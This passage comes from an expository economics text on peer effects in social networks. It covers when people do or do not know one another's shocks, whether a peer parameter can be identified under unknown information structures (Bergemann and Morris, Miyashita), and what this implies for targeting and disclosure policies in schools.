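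For example, suppose one person in a group of seven is the only core member, and the influence per friend is 0.1. Her effort is 2.16, compared with 1.70 under full information, because she thinks that several of her friends probably belong to the core and work hard. The other six know they are in the periphery, but they respond to her higher effort by exerting 1.22 instead of 1.17. When the core is large, its members underestimate its size and the gap reverses. Averaged over all the networks the seven people consider possible, effort is 1.89, slightly below the full-information average of 1.90.

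People don't need to guess the network's links if the network lasts long enough for them to adjust to one another week by week, as the three students in the line did.

### Large groups with many weak links

Uncertainty about links matters less in a large group where each link is weak. Economists can describe such a group with a graphon, a function W(u, v) that gives the probability of a link between people in positions u and v. A position is a number between 0 and 1, and might represent where somebody lives. In a graphon game there is a person at every position, and their efforts satisfy

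s(u) = m(u) + β ∫ W(u, v) s(v) dv.

Parise and Ozdaglar (2023), in *Graphon Games*, relate the equilibrium of this infinite game to a Bayes-Nash equilibrium on random networks. Suppose n people have random positions, each knows only her own position when she chooses, and each of her links has weight 1/(n−1). Each of the other n−1 people adds the integral above, divided by n−1, to the influence she expects. The total is the integral, so her best response is given by the graphon equation for any n.

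In a large group with many weak links, learning the actual links changes little because the weak links average out. Suppose each person in a group of 25 responds to each of the others with probability ½ and a weight of 1/24. Average effort then differs by less than 0.001 hours between people who know the whole network and people who know only their own links. The gap can persist in a large school where each student has a few close, mutual friends, because influence that runs back and forth between two friends still matters.

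### People who know their neighbourhood

Many people know more than their own links but less than the whole network. Canen, Schwartz and Song (2018), in *Estimating Local Interactions Among Many Agents Who Observe Their Neighbors*, study people who observe some of the shocks of those near them. To form correct beliefs in a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, these people would need to know the probability of every pattern of who observes whom across the network. Canen and colleagues consider this unrealistic and replace it with a rule of thumb, in which each person assumes her friends give other people roughly the same importance as she does.

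In the line of three students with β = 0.5, student 1 follows the rule of thumb by giving a weight of 1.2 to her own incentive, 0.6 to student 2's and 0 to student 3's. Under full information, the weights would be 7/6, 2/3 and 1/6. A more sophisticated student knows about people further away and assumes that the others follow the rule of thumb. Students at each higher level know about people further away still and assume that the others are one level below them. With incentives of 4, 2 and 3 hours, the efforts are as follows.

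| Level of sophistication | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 6 | 5 | 4.8 |
| One level higher | 6.5 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Two levels higher | 6.35 | 5 | 5.35 |
| Full information | 6.5 | 5 | 5.5 |

Canen and colleagues prove that choices approach the full-information equilibrium as information and sophistication both increase, provided nobody has a shock that others can never observe. In their simulations on random networks, the rule of thumb produces total spillovers similar to those under full information when β is between −0.5 and 0.5, but not when influence is very strong.

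Even if the incentives in this example consisted entirely of public characteristics, average effort would differ from the full-information level. The proof that the two games have equal average effort requires people to be right on average about each other's effort, and the rule of thumb does not ensure this. However, because people respond only to those nearby, an analyst can estimate the model from a sample of people and their surroundings without observing the whole network.

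### Yes-or-no choices

When people choose between two options, the average response to their friends' behaviour generally differs from the response to its average. Suppose Ana joins the debating club if

−1.5 + e + b > 0,

where e is a normally distributed shock with variance 1, and b is 1 if Ben joins and 0 if he does not. Ben ignores Ana and joins with probability ½. If Ana knows his decision, she joins with probability 31 percent when he joins and 7 percent when he does not, or 19 percent on average. If she knows only that he has a 50 percent chance of joining, she replaces b with ½ and joins with probability 16 percent.

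The difference almost disappears if Ana responds to the share of a large class that joins. If each of her 24 classmates joins independently with probability ½, that share is usually close to one half. Her probability of joining then averages 16.0 percent if she knows the actual share and is 15.9 percent if she knows only its expected value of one half.

When influence runs both ways, the full-information game can also have several equilibria. Suppose Ana and Ben each join if −0.2 + e + 0.4b > 0, where e is their own shock, b is now the other's choice, and the shocks are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. With private shocks, each joins with probability p = 0.4 + 0.2p, so p = 0.5. With full information, each always joins if their shock is above 0.2 and always stays out if it is below −0.2. If both shocks lie between −0.2 and 0.2, which happens in 4 percent of pairs, each wants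 to do whatever the other does, so both joining and both staying out are equilibria.

Average participation under full information is therefore between 48 and 52 percent, depending on how often such pairs settle on joining. If they join half the time, it is 50 percent, the same as with private shocks. So although the two games no longer always have the same mean, an analyst may be unable to tell them apart from averages unless she knows how people choose between equilibria.

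### How many clubs to join

Surveys often record choices as whole numbers, such as how many clubs a student belongs to. Houndetoungan (2025), in *Count Data Models with Heterogeneous Peer Effects under Rational Expectations*, models such choices as a private-information game with independent shocks. In the model, students dislike choosing a different number of activities than they expect their friends to choose. Each additional activity adds more disutility than the last, but the disutility need not be quadratic.

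A student takes up at least t activities if her own incentive, plus α times the average number she expects her friends to choose, exceeds a threshold γ_t. Here α measures her taste for conformity. Her expected number of activities is the sum of the probabilities that she passes each threshold:

E[y_i] = Σ_t F(m_i + α Σ_j a_ij E[y_j] − γ_t),

where F is the distribution function of the shocks, which Houndetoungan assumes to be symmetric around zero. If there is only one activity, this is a yes-or-no choice. The equilibrium is unique if an increase of one in the number she expects from her friends always raises her own expected number by less than one.

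In linear models, the analyst can identify the peer effect if some students have friends of friends who are not their own friends. Houndetoungan shows that the same condition is enough in a large class of non-linear models, provided that at least one characteristic of friends has a direct effect that the friends' responses do not cancel out. For the estimates, he also assumes normally distributed shocks.

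The data come from Add Health and cover 72,291 students in 120 schools. Students marked which of 33 clubs, organisations and teams they had joined or planned to join that school year. They marked 2.4 on average, and more than 99 percent marked fewer than ten. The table shows how much a student's expected number of activities rises when the number she expects from her friends rises by one.

| Model | Without school fixed effects | With school fixed effects |
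|---|---|---|
| Count model with flexible costs | 0.082 | 0.079 |
| Count model with quadratic costs | 0.543 | 0.369 |
| Tobit model (a linear model with a floor at zero) | 0.553 | 0.362 |

If the flexible model is right, the usual models overstate the peer effect several times over. Quadratic costs make the thresholds evenly spaced, which fits these data badly because most students do very little and a few do a great deal. The flexible model fits the observed distribution much better.

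Simulations support this. When Houndetoungan generates data with quadratic costs, all three methods recover the true effect of 0.43. When he uses other costs and a true effect of 0.265, the flexible model still recovers it on average, but the other two give about 0.37. In simulations with two groups, though, the quadratic model overstates peer effects on the group that does less and understates them on the group that does more.

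Shocks are private in both count models, so different assumptions about information do not explain the gap between them. An analyst who compared a linear full-information model with a flexible private-information one could therefore mistake a wrong assumption about costs for evidence about what students know.

Peer effects also vary by sex in the flexible model. When the expected average number of activities among a boy's female friends rises by one, his own expected number rises by 0.066, while the same increase among his male friends lowers it by 0.022. For girls, the effects are 0.030 for female friends and 0.061 for male friends. Many of the friends students named are missing from the data, and Houndetoungan does not correct for this, so these small differences may not be reliable.

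## What if the analyst does not know what people knew?

So far, the analyst has mostly compared two extremes, in which students know either everyone's shocks or only their own. Real students probably fit neither. Some have an older sister who took the same exam, some compare notes with friends, and all of them hear the same rumours. In *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information* (2013), Bergemann and Morris ask what an analyst can learn about a game if she allows for every possible information structure.

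### A return that everyone shares

Their game has a continuum of players, which means a population so large that no single player affects the average. The return to effort is the same for everybody, but the players may not know what it is. Suppose a school sets a new kind of exam every year, and the state, θ, measures how much studying for it pays off. Student i's best response is

y_i = r E_i[ȳ] + s E_i[θ] + k,

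where ȳ is the population's average effort and E_i is an expectation based on whatever she knows. The number r plays the role of β, but it can be negative as well as positive, as long as it is below 1. If r is positive, efforts are complements. If it is negative, they are substitutes, perhaps because students compete for a few university places and lose heart when others work hard. The number s measures how strongly a student responds to the state she expects, and k is a constant.

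The analyst has data for many years. She sees each student's effort and, once the exam is over, the state. She wants to recover r, s and k, but she doesn't know what the students had heard about the exam when they chose how much to study.

### A mediator who recommends efforts

To cover all information structures at once, Bergemann and Morris replace the students' signals with an imaginary mediator. The mediator knows the state and privately recommends an effort to each student, using a rule that everybody knows. A student who is told "12 hours" can infer something about the state and about what the others were probably told. If every student, knowing only the rule and her own recommendation, wants to follow any recommendation she might receive, the resulting joint distribution of efforts and the state is a Bayes correlated equilibrium.

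These equilibria are exactly the outcomes that can arise in a Bayes-Nash equilibrium under some information structure. To see why, suppose first that the students have signals of any kind and play a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. A mediator who saw all the signals could recommend to each student the effort she would have chosen anyway. The student would then know only the recommendation, which several different signals could have led to. But the recommended effort was best for her after each of those signals, so it is still best when she can't tell which of them occurred.

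Conversely, if every student follows a mediator's recommendations, we can treat each student's recommendation as her signal. Following the recommendation is then a Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

We assume the mediator knows the state, even though no student does. The noisy signals of many students can together reveal the state, so a mediator who didn't know it could not imitate every information structure.

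### What all the explanations share

Under every information structure, average effort is (k + sμ)/(1−r), where μ is the average state. This extends the earlier result that the full-information and private-information games have the same averages.

There is also a condition on variances. Suppose that effort and the state both have a standard deviation of 1, that a student's effort has a correlation of 0.8 with the state, and that two students' efforts have a correlation of 0.7. If all variables are normal, a student whose recommendation is one hour above average expects the state to be 0.8 above its average and the others to study 0.7 hours more than usual. The extra hour is a best response only if

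0.7r + 0.8s = 1.

In general, write ρ_y for the correlation between two students' efforts, ρ_θ for the correlation between effort and the state, and σ_y and σ_θ for the standard deviations. The condition is then

rρ_y + sρ_θσ_θ/σ_y = 1.

The remaining restrictions are that s must have the same sign as ρ_θ and that ρ_y must be at least ρ_θ². Because everyone's effort follows the state, efforts in the example have a correlation of at least 0.8² = 0.64, and the remaining 0.06 comes from errors that students share. Bergemann and Morris show that any normal distribution satisfying these conditions is a Bayes correlated equilibrium. Each can also arise when every student sees one private and one public signal of the state, and only one pair of signal precisions produces it. For non-normal distributions, the conditions still hold but no longer describe the outcome completely.

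### One set of data, three explanations

The variance condition is a single equation in r and s, so many pairs of values satisfy it. The table shows three such pairs and the signals that would produce the data in each case.

| | Complements | No interaction | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| s | 0.81 | 1.25 | 2.13 |
| Standard deviation of the private signal's error | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
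| Standard deviation of the public signal's error | 3.37 | 1.84 | 1.07 |
| Weight on the private signal | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Weight on the public signal | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Response to a one-unit rise in the state if everyone knew the state | 1.63 | 1.25 | 1.06 |

In all three cases, the weights add up to 0.8, so effort rises by 0.8 on average when the state rises by one unit. The private errors add 0.3 to the variance of effort, and the public error adds 0.06. The analyst sees the same data whether students encourage one another to study, as in the first case, ignore one another, as in the second, or discourage one another, as in the third.

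The cases differ in how the students use their signals. With r = 0.5, the private signal is 20 times as precise as the public one but gets only 10 times the weight. As in Murayama's model, students who want to do what others do rely on the public signal more than its precision justifies. With r = −1, the private signal is 1.25 times as precise but gets 2.5 times the weight, because these students want to avoid doing what others do. An analyst who doesn't know how precise the signals are can't tell whether the weights are out of proportion to their precision.

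Bergemann and Morris prove that the same problem arises for any data of this kind. The analyst can recover the sign of s, but her data fit every value of r below 1. In the example, s could be any number above 0.375. If everyone knew the state, each one-unit change in it would change effort by s/(1−r), which could be any number above 0.875.

They describe the difficulty as an attribution problem. If effort follows the state closely, students may care a great deal about the state, or they may care less but know it well. If the analyst knew that students ignored one another, the variance condition would imply that s is 1.25. If students might also respond to one another, she has one equation with two unknowns.

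The failure occurs even though all the students share a common prior and reason correctly from their signals. Information the analyst doesn't know about can also mislead them about other features of a game. For example, a test by de Paula and Tang assumes that players' private signals are independent and treats correlation between their choices as evidence of several equilibria. Bergemann and Morris point out that in their own game, which has only one equilibrium, signals the analyst can't see could produce the same correlation.

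### What the analyst gains by knowing the signals

If the analyst knows how precise the two signals are, she can recover both r and s. Suppose she knows that the standard deviations of the errors are 0.96 and 1.07, as in the last column of the table. The public error adds 0.06 to the variance of effort, so the weight on the public signal is √0.06/1.07, or about 0.23. The weights add up to 0.8, so the private signal has a weight of 0.57. In equilibrium,

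private weight / public weight = (1−r) × private precision / public precision.

The ratio of the weights is 2.5 and the ratio of the precisions is 1.25, so 1−r = 2 and r = −1. The variance condition then gives s = 2.13.

This method requires both signals to be informative but imperfect. If everyone knows the state exactly, they all study (k + sθ)/(1−r) hours, and the analyst can recover only the ratio s/(1−r) from the data. So knowing that players have full information doesn't help the analyst recover r when the state is the same for everybody.

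An analyst rarely knows exactly how precise people's signals are, but she may know a minimum. Suppose every student takes a practice test whose result measures the state with an error whose standard deviation is at most 0.8, so students know at least this much. With the data in the example, r must then be at least 0.16, so efforts are complements. Suppose instead that the headmaster gives a speech about the exam, which measures the state with an error whose standard deviation is at most 1.5. Then r can be at most −0.28, so efforts are substitutes. If the analyst were certain of both facts, no value of r would fit, and she would have to reject the model.

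Bergemann and Morris show in general that assuming a minimum precision for the private signal rules out low values of r, while assuming one for the public signal rules out high values. Unless r is zero, a high enough minimum for one of the two signals reveals the sign of r.

The idea applies beyond games with linear best responses. In *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, Bergemann and Morris (2016) characterise the outcomes that are possible when the analyst knows some of the players' signals but they may have others. They find that this set shrinks when the known signals are more informative. A student with a practice-test result will follow a mediator's recommendation only if the recommended action is best given both the recommendation and her result, so the mediator has fewer ways to make recommendations she will follow.

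### Why other results are more optimistic

Blume and colleagues call the central message of their 2015 article "fundamentally optimistic" because they find that most linear models of social interaction are identified. Both articles study linear best responses with a common prior, and neither assumes full information. They reach different conclusions because they differ in what the analyst can be sure people knew.

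To see this, rearrange the best response in the exam game. The quantity

y_i − rȳ − sθ − k

depends only on student i's errors in forecasting ȳ and θ. These errors average zero, and they are unrelated to anything she knew when she made her choice. The first property gives the condition on average effort. For the second, the analyst needs a variable that she observes and that the student certainly knew. The only one available is the student's own effort, which gives the variance condition. The analyst therefore has two equations for the three unknowns r, s and k.

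Blume and colleagues, by contrast, assume that the analyst and every student know everybody's public characteristics, and that private types are uncorrelated with these characteristics. Each classmate's family income therefore gives the analyst another equation. She can't use a student's own effort in the same way, because it also depends on a private shock that she doesn't see. But if she knows the network, the characteristics are enough, apart from cases like the reflection problem.

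Students must know these characteristics, which must differ across students. If the characteristics were the same for everyone, like a state that everyone observes, the analyst could recover only s/(1−r).

Even one known personal characteristic would solve the problem in the exam game. Suppose each student also has a personal return v_i, perhaps because the course she wants to take puts extra weight on the exam. She knows v_i, the analyst observes it, and it is unrelated to everything else in the game. Her best response is now

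y_i = r E_i[ȳ] + s(E_i[θ] + v_i) + k.

In a large population, nobody else responds to a student's v_i, so an extra unit of it raises that student's effort by exactly s. Suppose the rest of the student's effort has the same variance and correlations as in the example. Then a slope of 0.81 implies that r is 0.5, a slope of 1.25 implies that r is 0, and a slope of 2.13 implies that r is −1. The analyst has to assume that students respond equally strongly to personal and shared returns, but she doesn't need to know anything about their signals.

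The optimistic result weakens when public characteristics reveal something about private types. Blume and colleagues consider students who choose their friends after learning their own types. If Ana sees that Ben has become friends with somebody, she may infer how ambitious he is from his family background. Her beliefs about his type then depend on public characteristics, and the analyst may confuse the effect of those beliefs with the effect of the characteristics. Blume and colleagues argue that the analyst can still separate the two as long as the beliefs are not linear in the characteristics. That condition fails when types and characteristics are jointly normal, because the beliefs are then linear.

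### Two readings of the same model

The two articles also disagree about what people know in Manski's model, which started this literature. Bergemann and Morris write that Manski considered a setting with complete information, and they compare his regression with the version of their game in which everyone knows the state. Blume and colleagues treat his model as the large-group limit of their private-information game.

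Manski's 1991 working paper is consistent with both the private-information and full-information versions. It assumes that the unobserved part of behaviour averages zero among people with the same attributes, which rules out unobserved influences shared by a whole reference group. In a very large group, personal shocks then cancel out, so people respond to the same average whether or not they know one another's shocks.

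The private-information and full-information readings differ when a group shares something that the analyst doesn't see or that its members don't fully know. If this year's exam is unusually important, average effort depends on how many students have realised it. The actual average differs from what many of them expected, and the analyst has to decide whether they responded to the actual average or the expected one. Manski's assumption excludes such cases.

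Bergemann and Morris study a game with no contextual effects and no unobserved influences on the group. Manski found that the parameters of such a model can be recovered. Bergemann and Morris show that even in this game, an analyst who doesn't know the students' signals can't recover the sign of r.

### What behaviour reveals about information

The analyst can also ask what people's behaviour reveals about their information. Miyashita studies this in the June 2026 version of *Identification of Information Structures in Bayesian Games*, for games with quadratic payoffs and normal signals. People in these games may differ in how they respond to the state and to one another, and the influences between them may have any sign.

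In what Miyashita calls a canonical information structure, each person receives a single signal

S_i = h_iθ + ε_i,

scaled to have a variance of 1. The number h_i, which can't be negative, measures how strongly the signal depends on the state. The errors ε_i are unrelated to the state but may be correlated between people. For given payoffs, every information structure leads to the same behaviour as some canonical one. The reason is the same as for the mediator, since a canonical signal is simply a person's equilibrium action, rescaled and, if necessary, with its sign reversed.

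The analyst can therefore recover the canonical structure directly from behaviour. She needs to know how the state varies from year to year and how each person's effort is distributed at two values of the state. In practice, she has to observe many similar people in at least two years. In the example with correlations of 0.8 and 0.7, she would proceed as follows.

- Comparing the two years, she finds that average effort rises by 0.8 hours for each unit of the state.
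- Within a year, the variance of effort is 0.36 and the covariance between two students is 0.06.
- Effort already has an overall variance of 1, so no rescaling is necessary. The signal has h = 0.8, and its errors have a variance of 0.36 and a covariance of 0.06.

These steps don't involve r or s, so the analyst doesn't need to know the payoffs. The same canonical structure fits all three columns of the earlier table. The method fails for a person whose effort never varies. If a person's effort varies but its average is the same in both years, some signs remain ambiguous.

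The canonical structure may not be the true one, but it gives a minimum for what each person knew. A student's effort depends only on her signals, so her signals must predict the state at least as well as her effort does. In the example, her effort explains 0.8², or 64 percent, of the variance of the state, so her signals must explain at least that much. By the same argument, her signals must explain at least 0.7², or 49 percent, of the variance of another student's effort.

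Miyashita shows that the minimum for the state is exact when people don't interact. When students do interact, they weight their signals partly to predict one another, so their effort need not reflect everything they know about the state. The signals in the earlier table remove 65 percent of the variance when r = 0.5, 64 percent when r = 0 and 66 percent when r = −1, so the minimum is close to the truth in all three cases. But r = −10 fits the same data if s = 10, and the two signals then remove 84 percent. With r = −10, students want so strongly to avoid doing what others do that they respond only weakly to good public information.

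### When the payoffs change

The difference between the canonical structure and the true one can matter when a policy changes the payoffs. Miyashita's main example is a tax on firms that sell the same product. The price before tax is θ − Y, where θ is the unknown strength of demand and Y is total output. A firm that produces x has costs of x²/2. With a tax rate of t, its best output is

(1−t)E_i[θ − Y],

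so r = −(1−t) and s = 1−t. A higher tax makes firms respond less to demand and less to one another.

Suppose demand has mean 0 and variance 1, and each firm sees a private and a public signal of it, each with error variance 1. Without a tax, firms put a weight of 0.25 on the private signal and 0.125 on the public one, and the variance of a firm's output is 0.219. A canonical structure reproduces this behaviour exactly by giving each firm a single signal that has a correlation of 0.80 with demand and 0.71 with another firm's signal.

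Now the government introduces a tax of 50 percent. Firms with two signals change the weights to 0.143 on the private signal and 0.095 on the public one, so the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5. They rely relatively more on the public signal because what other firms do matters less to them. Firms with the canonical signal can't make this adjustment, since their single signal combines the private and public evidence in the old proportions. The variance of output is 0.086 with the true signals and 0.087 with the canonical one.

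When average demand is zero and the tax rate is t, expected tax revenue is t/(1−t) times the variance of output, so the two are equal at a rate of 50 percent. A tax authority that assumed the canonical structure was correct would overestimate revenue by only about 1 percent.

The error can be much larger if a policy reverses the direction of the interaction. Suppose students have the same two signals, again with s = 1 and r = −1. Here r is negative because only a fixed number of students can get top marks. The school then introduces group projects, which raise r to 0.5. The students now put twice as much weight on the public signal as on the private one, and the variance of their effort is 2.24. The canonical structure fitted the earlier data perfectly, but it predicts a variance of 1.56.

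An authority that knows how a tax affects payoffs can avoid such errors by using only the minimum that firms must have known. Before the tax, a firm's output removes 64 percent of the variance of demand. Miyashita derives from this share a level of revenue that the authority can count on whatever the firms' true signals are:

0.64 × t(1−t)/(2−t)².

With a 50 percent tax, the guaranteed revenue is 0.071 and the actual revenue is 0.086. The authority would collect 0.071 if every firm had the same information and the firms' signals removed only 64 percent of the variance. In the example, firms' outputs had a correlation of 0.71 before the tax, so the firms didn't all have the same information, and the guarantee is probably too cautious.

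## Do the two games give the same policy advice?

The two games lead to the same advice about changes that everybody sees, as long as the aim is to raise average effort. An announced change becomes part of the public incentives m, and average effort is Mm in both games. But a change that only the recipient sees acts like a shock, and shocks affect other students' effort only under full information.

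### Announced and unannounced help

Suppose a school gives the middle student in the line of three a tutor, which raises her incentive by one hour. As before, β = 0.5. If the school announces this, total effort rises by 8/3 hours in both games, as it did when the school announced her scholarship. If the school tells only her, the total still rises by 8/3 hours under full information, because her neighbours find out anyway, but by only 1 hour under private information, because they don't change their effort.

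Let d list the hours that a programme adds to each student's incentive. If everyone knows d, average efforts rise by Md in both games. If each student knows only about her own help and the others suspect nothing, efforts rise by d in the private-information game.

Some cases fall in between, as when neighbours told each other their shocks. Suppose only a group of people know about the help, and each of them knows that the others in the group know. We can then delete everyone else's rows and columns from A and apply the full-information formula to the group. If student 1 gets the tutor and only student 2 hears of it, the total rises by about 1.43 hours, compared with 1 if nobody else knew and 1.67 if everyone did.

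An estimate of β therefore can't predict the effect of an unannounced programme. A researcher can estimate β = 0.5 from average efforts in either game, and the total effect could be 1 or 8/3. The gap grows with β. Lewbel and colleagues estimate β at 0.85 for small classes. At that value, raising one student's incentive by a point in an equal-weights class adds 6.7 points to the class total if everyone knows about the increase, but only 1 if it stays secret and shocks are private.

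The programme may not stay secret if the school repeats it, because students come to expect help even when they can't see who gets it. Suppose each student in the line has an independent 50 percent chance of a one-hour boost, and everyone knows the odds but learns only their own result. Because everyone knows the expected boost is half an hour, each student studies one hour more. Winners then add half an hour and losers subtract half an hour, so winners study 1.5 extra hours and losers 0.5. Total study time rises by 3 hours on average, the same as if the school published the results. But a researcher who compared winners with losers would find a difference of one hour and could miss the hour that everyone gained.

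The effect of help also depends on whether the recipient recognises it. In the earlier example, Ana's and Ben's private shocks have a correlation of 0.8. If Ana secretly gets a better textbook and knows that Ben doesn't have it, she studies one hour more. If she finds the subject more interesting than usual, she infers that Ben probably does too, and she studies 1.67 hours more.

A school could find out how much students know about each other's tutoring by randomising the announcement separately from the tutoring itself. Some middle students would get a tutor secretly, some would get one publicly, and some would get none. Under full information, the neighbours of tutored students would study 2/3 of an hour more whether or not the tutoring was announced. Under private information, they would do so only if it was announced. The announcement would have to avoid suggesting that studying had become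 more worthwhile for everyone, since news about a peer can also change a person's view of the return to studying. Zenou notes that peer-effect regressions rarely separate such mechanisms. One exception Zenou names is work by Bursztyn and colleagues on financial decisions, which distinguishes between learning from peers and the direct effect of peers on utility.

### Equal averages, unequal welfare

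Under complementarity, a student's expected utility when she chooses is

y_i(r_i + βE_i[ȳ_i]) − ½y_i².

Her best response makes the bracket equal to y_i, so the expression reduces to ½y_i². Averaging over all possible shocks gives

½E[y_i²] = ½(ŷ_i² + Var(y_i)).

Miyashita and Ui (2023), in *LQG Information Design*, derive this formula for any information structure in games with normally distributed incentives. The average ŷ_i is the same under every information structure, so information affects welfare only through the variance.

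In the line with unit-variance independent shocks, the middle student studies 5 hours on average. The variance of her effort is 2 under full information and 1 under private information. Her expected utility is therefore ½(25 + 2) = 13.5 under full information and ½(25 + 1) = 13 under private information.

| | Average effort | Expected utility, private information | Expected utility, full information |
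|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 6.5 | 21.63 | 22.04 |
| Student 2 | 5 | 13 | 13.5 |
| Student 3 | 5.5 | 15.63 | 16.04 |

Variation helps the students because they study most in the weeks when studying is most worthwhile. Under full information, their friends also study more in those weeks, which makes the extra work even more productive. The gain is small here, but with β = 0.85 and a pair of friends, the variance of each student's effort would be about 22 under full information and 1 under private information.

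The conformity formula has an extra term because a student who wants to conform also dislikes variation in her peers' effort. With φ = 1 and private returns that produce the same efforts, full information still helps all three students, by 0.58 for the middle one and 0.33 for each of the others.

These comparisons hold the shocks fixed. If we instead fit both games to the same data, they imply the same current welfare under complementarity, because expected utility depends only on the mean and variance of effort, and the analyst observes both. The games still imply different effects of giving students more information, because students in the full-information game already know everything.

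### Whom to help

Zenou lists microfinance, research spending and crime among the areas where policymakers could gain by targeting central people. Suppose the school can raise one student's incentive by an hour and must choose whom to help. The table shows how much total effort and total expected utility rise under complementarity.

| Student helped | Effort, announced | Effort, secret | Utility, announced | Utility, secret |
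|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 1.67 | 1 | 10.9 | 8.25 |
| Student 2 | 2.67 | 1 | 16 | 11.5 |
| Student 3 | 1.67 | 1 | 9.9 | 7.25 |

The columns for announced help apply to both games, because the announcement changes average effort equally in both and doesn't change the variances. The columns for secret help apply to the private-information game. When help is secret, a school that wants to raise total effort has no reason to prefer any student. A school that wants to raise utility should still choose student 2, because her extra hour makes both neighbours' work more productive even if they don't know about it. Announcing her tutor adds 4.5 to total utility at no cost.

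The key-player ranking can even reverse when the other students don't know that someone is absent. If student 2 leaves the group and everyone knows, total effort falls by 10 hours on average in both games, more than if either of the others leaves. Under private information, if a student stays at home for a week without the others knowing, the total falls only by her own hours. The loss is then largest for student 1, who studies 6.5 hours, and smallest for student 2, who studies 5.

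Many programmes help several people at once. Galeotti, Golub and Goyal (2017), in *Targeting Interventions in Networks*, study a planner who can raise or lower each person's incentive, at a cost equal to the sum of the squared changes. They assume symmetric influence. If the planner wants to raise total effort and efforts are complements, the best changes are proportional to Katz-Bonacich centrality. If she wants to raise total utility and has a large budget, they are nearly proportional to eigenvector centrality, which makes each person's score proportional to the sum of her neighbours' scores. When the three students respond to the sum of their neighbours' efforts with a strength of 0.5, the first rule divides help 3 : 4 : 3 and the second 1 : 1.41 : 1.

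For strategic substitutes, the advice is to push neighbours' incentives in opposite directions. Suppose Ana and Ben respond to each other's effort with β = −0.5. Raising both incentives by an hour raises each effort by only 2/3 of an hour, because each person's effort discourages the other's. Raising Ana's incentive by an hour and lowering Ben's by the same amount raises her effort by two hours and lowers his by two hours.

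Galeotti and colleagues let the planner be unsure of people's incentives, but they assume that people know everyone's incentives. Their advice about average incentives also holds in the private-information game if the planner announces the changes. If each person knows only about her own change, the pattern of changes no longer matters for effort. Raising Ana's incentive and lowering Ben's then changes their efforts by only +1 and −1.

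They also consider a planner who can change how much incentives vary, and the advice to this planner depends on the game. Under full information, adding 1 to the variance of student 2's shock in the line raises the sum of the three effort variances by 8/3, while doing the same for student 1 or student 3 raises it by 1.5. If the shocks are private and independent, the sum rises by 1 whichever student's variance is increased.

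*Stochastic Graphon Games with Interventions* (2025) extends the theory of Galeotti and colleagues to games that unfold over time and have infinitely many players. Targeting is harder when players make yes-or-no choices, because the full-information game can then have several equilibria. According to *Robust Network Targeting with Multiple Nash Equilibria* (2024), a planner must search through all of them for every possible set of shocks.

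### Should the school tell students more?

Disclosure can itself be a policy. Suppose the school knows how much the new exam rewards studying, but neither Ana nor Ben does. This return is the same for both and has a variance of 1. The table shows how much disclosure raises their combined expected utility compared with telling them nothing.

| What the school does | Complements, β = 0.5 | Substitutes, β = −0.5 |
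|---|---|---|
| Tells both | 4 | 0.44 |
| Tells only Ana | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When efforts are complements, each player gains if the other also knows the return, since both then work hard when it is high. It is better to tell only one player the return when efforts are substitutes, because two informed players would work hard at the same time and make each other's effort less valuable.

The school can treat Ana and Ben equally and still achieve the total of 0.5 by giving each a noisy report of the return, with errors that are equal in size and opposite in sign. Each report alone removes half the variance of the return, and the two together reveal it exactly. Miyashita and Ui find that this kind of disclosure is best when everyone cares about the same unknown, people have interchangeable places in the network, and substitution is strong. With complements or weak substitution, it is best to tell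 everyone everything.

How negative peer influence can be before full disclosure stops being best depends on the network. Consider four people, and let b be the total influence on each of them, which is negative for substitutes. If everyone is linked to everyone else, full disclosure is best as long as b is at least −0.6. If they form a ring, b must be at least −1/3. The limit is stricter for the ring because the planner can divide people into two sets with links only between the sets, and give linked people opposite errors. When everyone is linked, any division into two sets leaves some linked people with similar errors.

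Smolin and Yamashita (2025) show in *Information Design in Smooth Games* that, in a broad class of symmetric games with one shared unknown, it is optimal to tell some people everything and the rest nothing, whatever the unknown's distribution. In their example, investors decide how much to put into a project of uncertain quality, and informing only one of them maximises the project's expected return. Informing exactly half of a population would polarise its forecasts as much as possible.

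When incentives differ between people, full disclosure may not be the best policy, even with complements. Suppose Ana's and Ben's incentives are independent with variance 1, β = 0.5, and neither student knows either incentive. If the school reveals both incentives, the variance of each student's effort is 2.22. The school can do better by recommending an effort level to each student without revealing the two incentives separately. The recommended effort differs from its average by 1.28 times the deviation of the student's own incentive from its mean, plus 0.87 times the deviation of the other's. Both students are willing to follow this advice, and the variance rises to 2.39. The correlation between their efforts also rises from 0.80 to 0.93, which makes the efforts more productive together. Miyashita and Ui prove that in such cases full disclosure is best only if people don't influence each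 other.

This kind of advice works only if the school knows more about the students' incentives than they do. If Ana and Ben already know their own incentives, as in the private-information game, the school can't make them less certain of those incentives, and its best option for this pair is to reveal both.

So far, a student has benefited from her peers' effort only because it makes her own more productive. If friends' smoking also harms her in direct proportion to how much they smoke, disclosure doesn't change the average harm, because it doesn't change average smoking. But disclosure can matter if variation in her peers' behavior also harms her. Ui's (2020) *LQG Information Design*, an earlier paper with the same title as Miyashita and Ui's, compares two public-goods games that lead to opposite advice.

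In a simple version, three students each contribute a separate part to a joint project, and each extra hour on a part adds less than the one before. Suppose a student learns how burdensome her work is this week, and this burden has a variance of 1. She adjusts her hours and gains 0.25 on average, but the project becomes less reliable and each of the other two loses 0.25, so the group would be better off if she didn't know. If she instead learns how much her work would add to the project, she works more when her hours are worth more to everybody, and all three students gain 1.

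### When an announcement does harm

In Murayama's model, each person's loss is a weighted average of the squared distances from her action to the truth and to the actions of the people she wants to match. A public signal can leave Ana worse off because Ben and Cara follow it too closely. The model also gives an exact condition for an announcement to lower total welfare.

Suppose two leaders each put a weight of 0.95 on matching the other, and some followers each put a weight of 0.3 on matching one of the leaders. Everyone has a private signal whose error has a standard deviation of 1. The school then makes a vague announcement whose error has a standard deviation of 3.

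| | Expected loss without the announcement | Expected loss with it |
|---|---|---|
| Each leader | 1.95 | 0.40 |
| Each follower | 1.30 | 1.49 |

Someone who only wanted to be right would give the announcement a weight of 0.1, but the leaders give it 0.69. The leaders' typical distance from the truth doubles, which puts the followers in Ana's position. If there are 16 or more followers, their losses outweigh the leaders' gains.

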